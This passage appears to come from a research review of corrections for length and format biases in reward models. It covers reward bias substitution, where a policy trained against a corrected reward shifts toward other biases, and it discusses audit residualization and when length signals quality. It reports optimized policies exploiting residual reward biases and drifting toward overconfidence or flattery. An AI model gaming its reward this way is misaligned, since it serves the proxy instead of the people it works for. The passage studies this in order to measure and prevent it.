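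The correction also helped when Huang and colleagues used it to train policies. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to prefer the best ones. Using corrected rather than original rewards raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, by about 9.5 and 7 points. These win rates adjust for the judge's preference for length, so longer answers alone do not explain the gains.

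### When a policy optimizes the corrected reward

A policy writes the answers that its reward model scores, whereas a classifier's predictions do not change its test examples. The policy can therefore exploit a small remaining bias to a far greater degree than appears in the training pairs. In a summarization test by Shen and colleagues, removing the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point increased the average summary length from 51 to 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

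*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) retested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models by generating several answers to each prompt and selecting the one with the highest reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. Win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

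#### A length penalty that lowers accuracy

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. As the penalty increased, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

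Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, since correcting one bias shifts optimization to another. Removing a shortcut from a classifier can have a similar effect. They suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, and that reward models treat the resulting answers as confident. However, the experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since the shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the policy needed. It also does not show whether a product of experts would have the same side effect, because it tested only a fixed penalty.

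The strength of the effect varies among the other biases. In the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to the user. Such a penalty could plausibly encourage flattery, because Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

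#### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the shift

A simple case from their theory shows how a policy can change in a way that the reward does not directly encourage. Suppose a policy's answers vary in several features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features with weights $c$. If the features have a normal distribution, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original policy shifts their averages by

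$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reward's weight on length is 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. Rewarding length then lowers average confidence by 0.5. Removing length from the reward therefore makes average confidence 0.5 higher than under the original reward, even though the reward's weight on confidence has not changed.

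The size of this shift depends on how the features vary in the policy's own answers, which a fixed test set doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, with the same test data, reward and correction, the outcome can differ depending on the starting policy. The correction can succeed, succeed but also strengthen another bias, produce a harmful substitution, or remove something useful. No score computed from the test data distinguishes these four cases, even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

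Researchers therefore have to compare policies trained or selected with and without the correction, and measure both answer quality and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery across two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects.

### Subtracting a format-only prediction

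Reward models also score answers in audits, where the scores are not used to train a policy. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studies a correction called residualization, which predicts a score from surface features alone and subtracts the prediction. Huang and colleagues do something similar with length.

Their clearest test uses 353 programming problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution and one with a bug, then made a second version of each by adding comments and a description of the function. Unit tests confirmed that the additions did not change whether the code worked. They scored all four versions with a small public reward model from 2023, then predicted each score from nine format features, including length and the number of comments.

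| Measure | Original score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Prefers plain correct code to commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Prefers commented correct code to plain buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

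The correction made the effect of comments on the reward model's scores statistically indistinguishable from zero, and hardly changed the score difference between correct and buggy code. This worked because format was unrelated to correctness in the experiment's design. For the same reason, a biased model trained to predict correctness from format would have learned nothing, even though the reward model's scores clearly depended on format.

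A linear correction for length alone made the problem worse, raising the effect of adding a description to correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The reward model favored function descriptions but penalized short comments, so no single relation to length described its behavior. More flexible length corrections did less damage but also failed. Even a correction using the full set of format features did not transfer to three other comment styles. It overshot on one, reduced the effect on another and increased it on the third.

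The results are much less favorable where format and quality are related. Weon and Kang tested a model that decides whether a sentence answers a question, using surface features such as the words the two share. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a correct sentence scores above an incorrect one. Subtraction raised AUC from 0.706 to 0.882 on examples where the surface features predicted the wrong label, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 on all examples. Every comparable dataset with a gain on the selected examples also had a loss overall.

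Evaluating a correction only on examples that the surface predictor gets wrong biases the result in the correction's favor. In a simulation where the original score did not use the surface feature, subtracting the surface predictor's score still raised AUC on these examples from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.748. The same caution applies to results on MNLI's hard split.

Newer models may need this correction less. In four tests with recent language models as judges, surface features explained at most about 3% of the variation in scores, compared with 28% for the reward model in the programming test. Weon and Kang consider four tests too few to show how common such biases are now.

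### When length is a sign of quality

Huang and colleagues' correction assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. This is plausible when the extra words are padding, but not when a question needs several steps or a full list of precautions. In those cases, subtracting the average effect of length also removes part of the score that reflects real quality.

To show how large the damage can be, Weon and Kang selected programming solutions so that the correct ones were increasingly likely to have comments, then applied the format correction to three language-model judges that could already identify correct code well. The correction did no harm when comments and correctness were unrelated, but it lowered the judges' rate of preferring correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points when the two matched perfectly. In a separate simulation, harmful corrections passed every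 check made beforehand, so researchers cannot rely on such checks to tell whether length is a legitimate signal.

Preference data alone cannot settle the question either, because people who prefer a longer answer may value its length or its content. Pairs that differ only in padding can measure the bias directly, as the added comments did for code, but they are harder to make for open-ended answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated length effect and measuring the resulting policy's quality at several correction strengths. If a partial correction improves quality where the full one lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the policy worse, the reward model probably needed length as a signal of quality.
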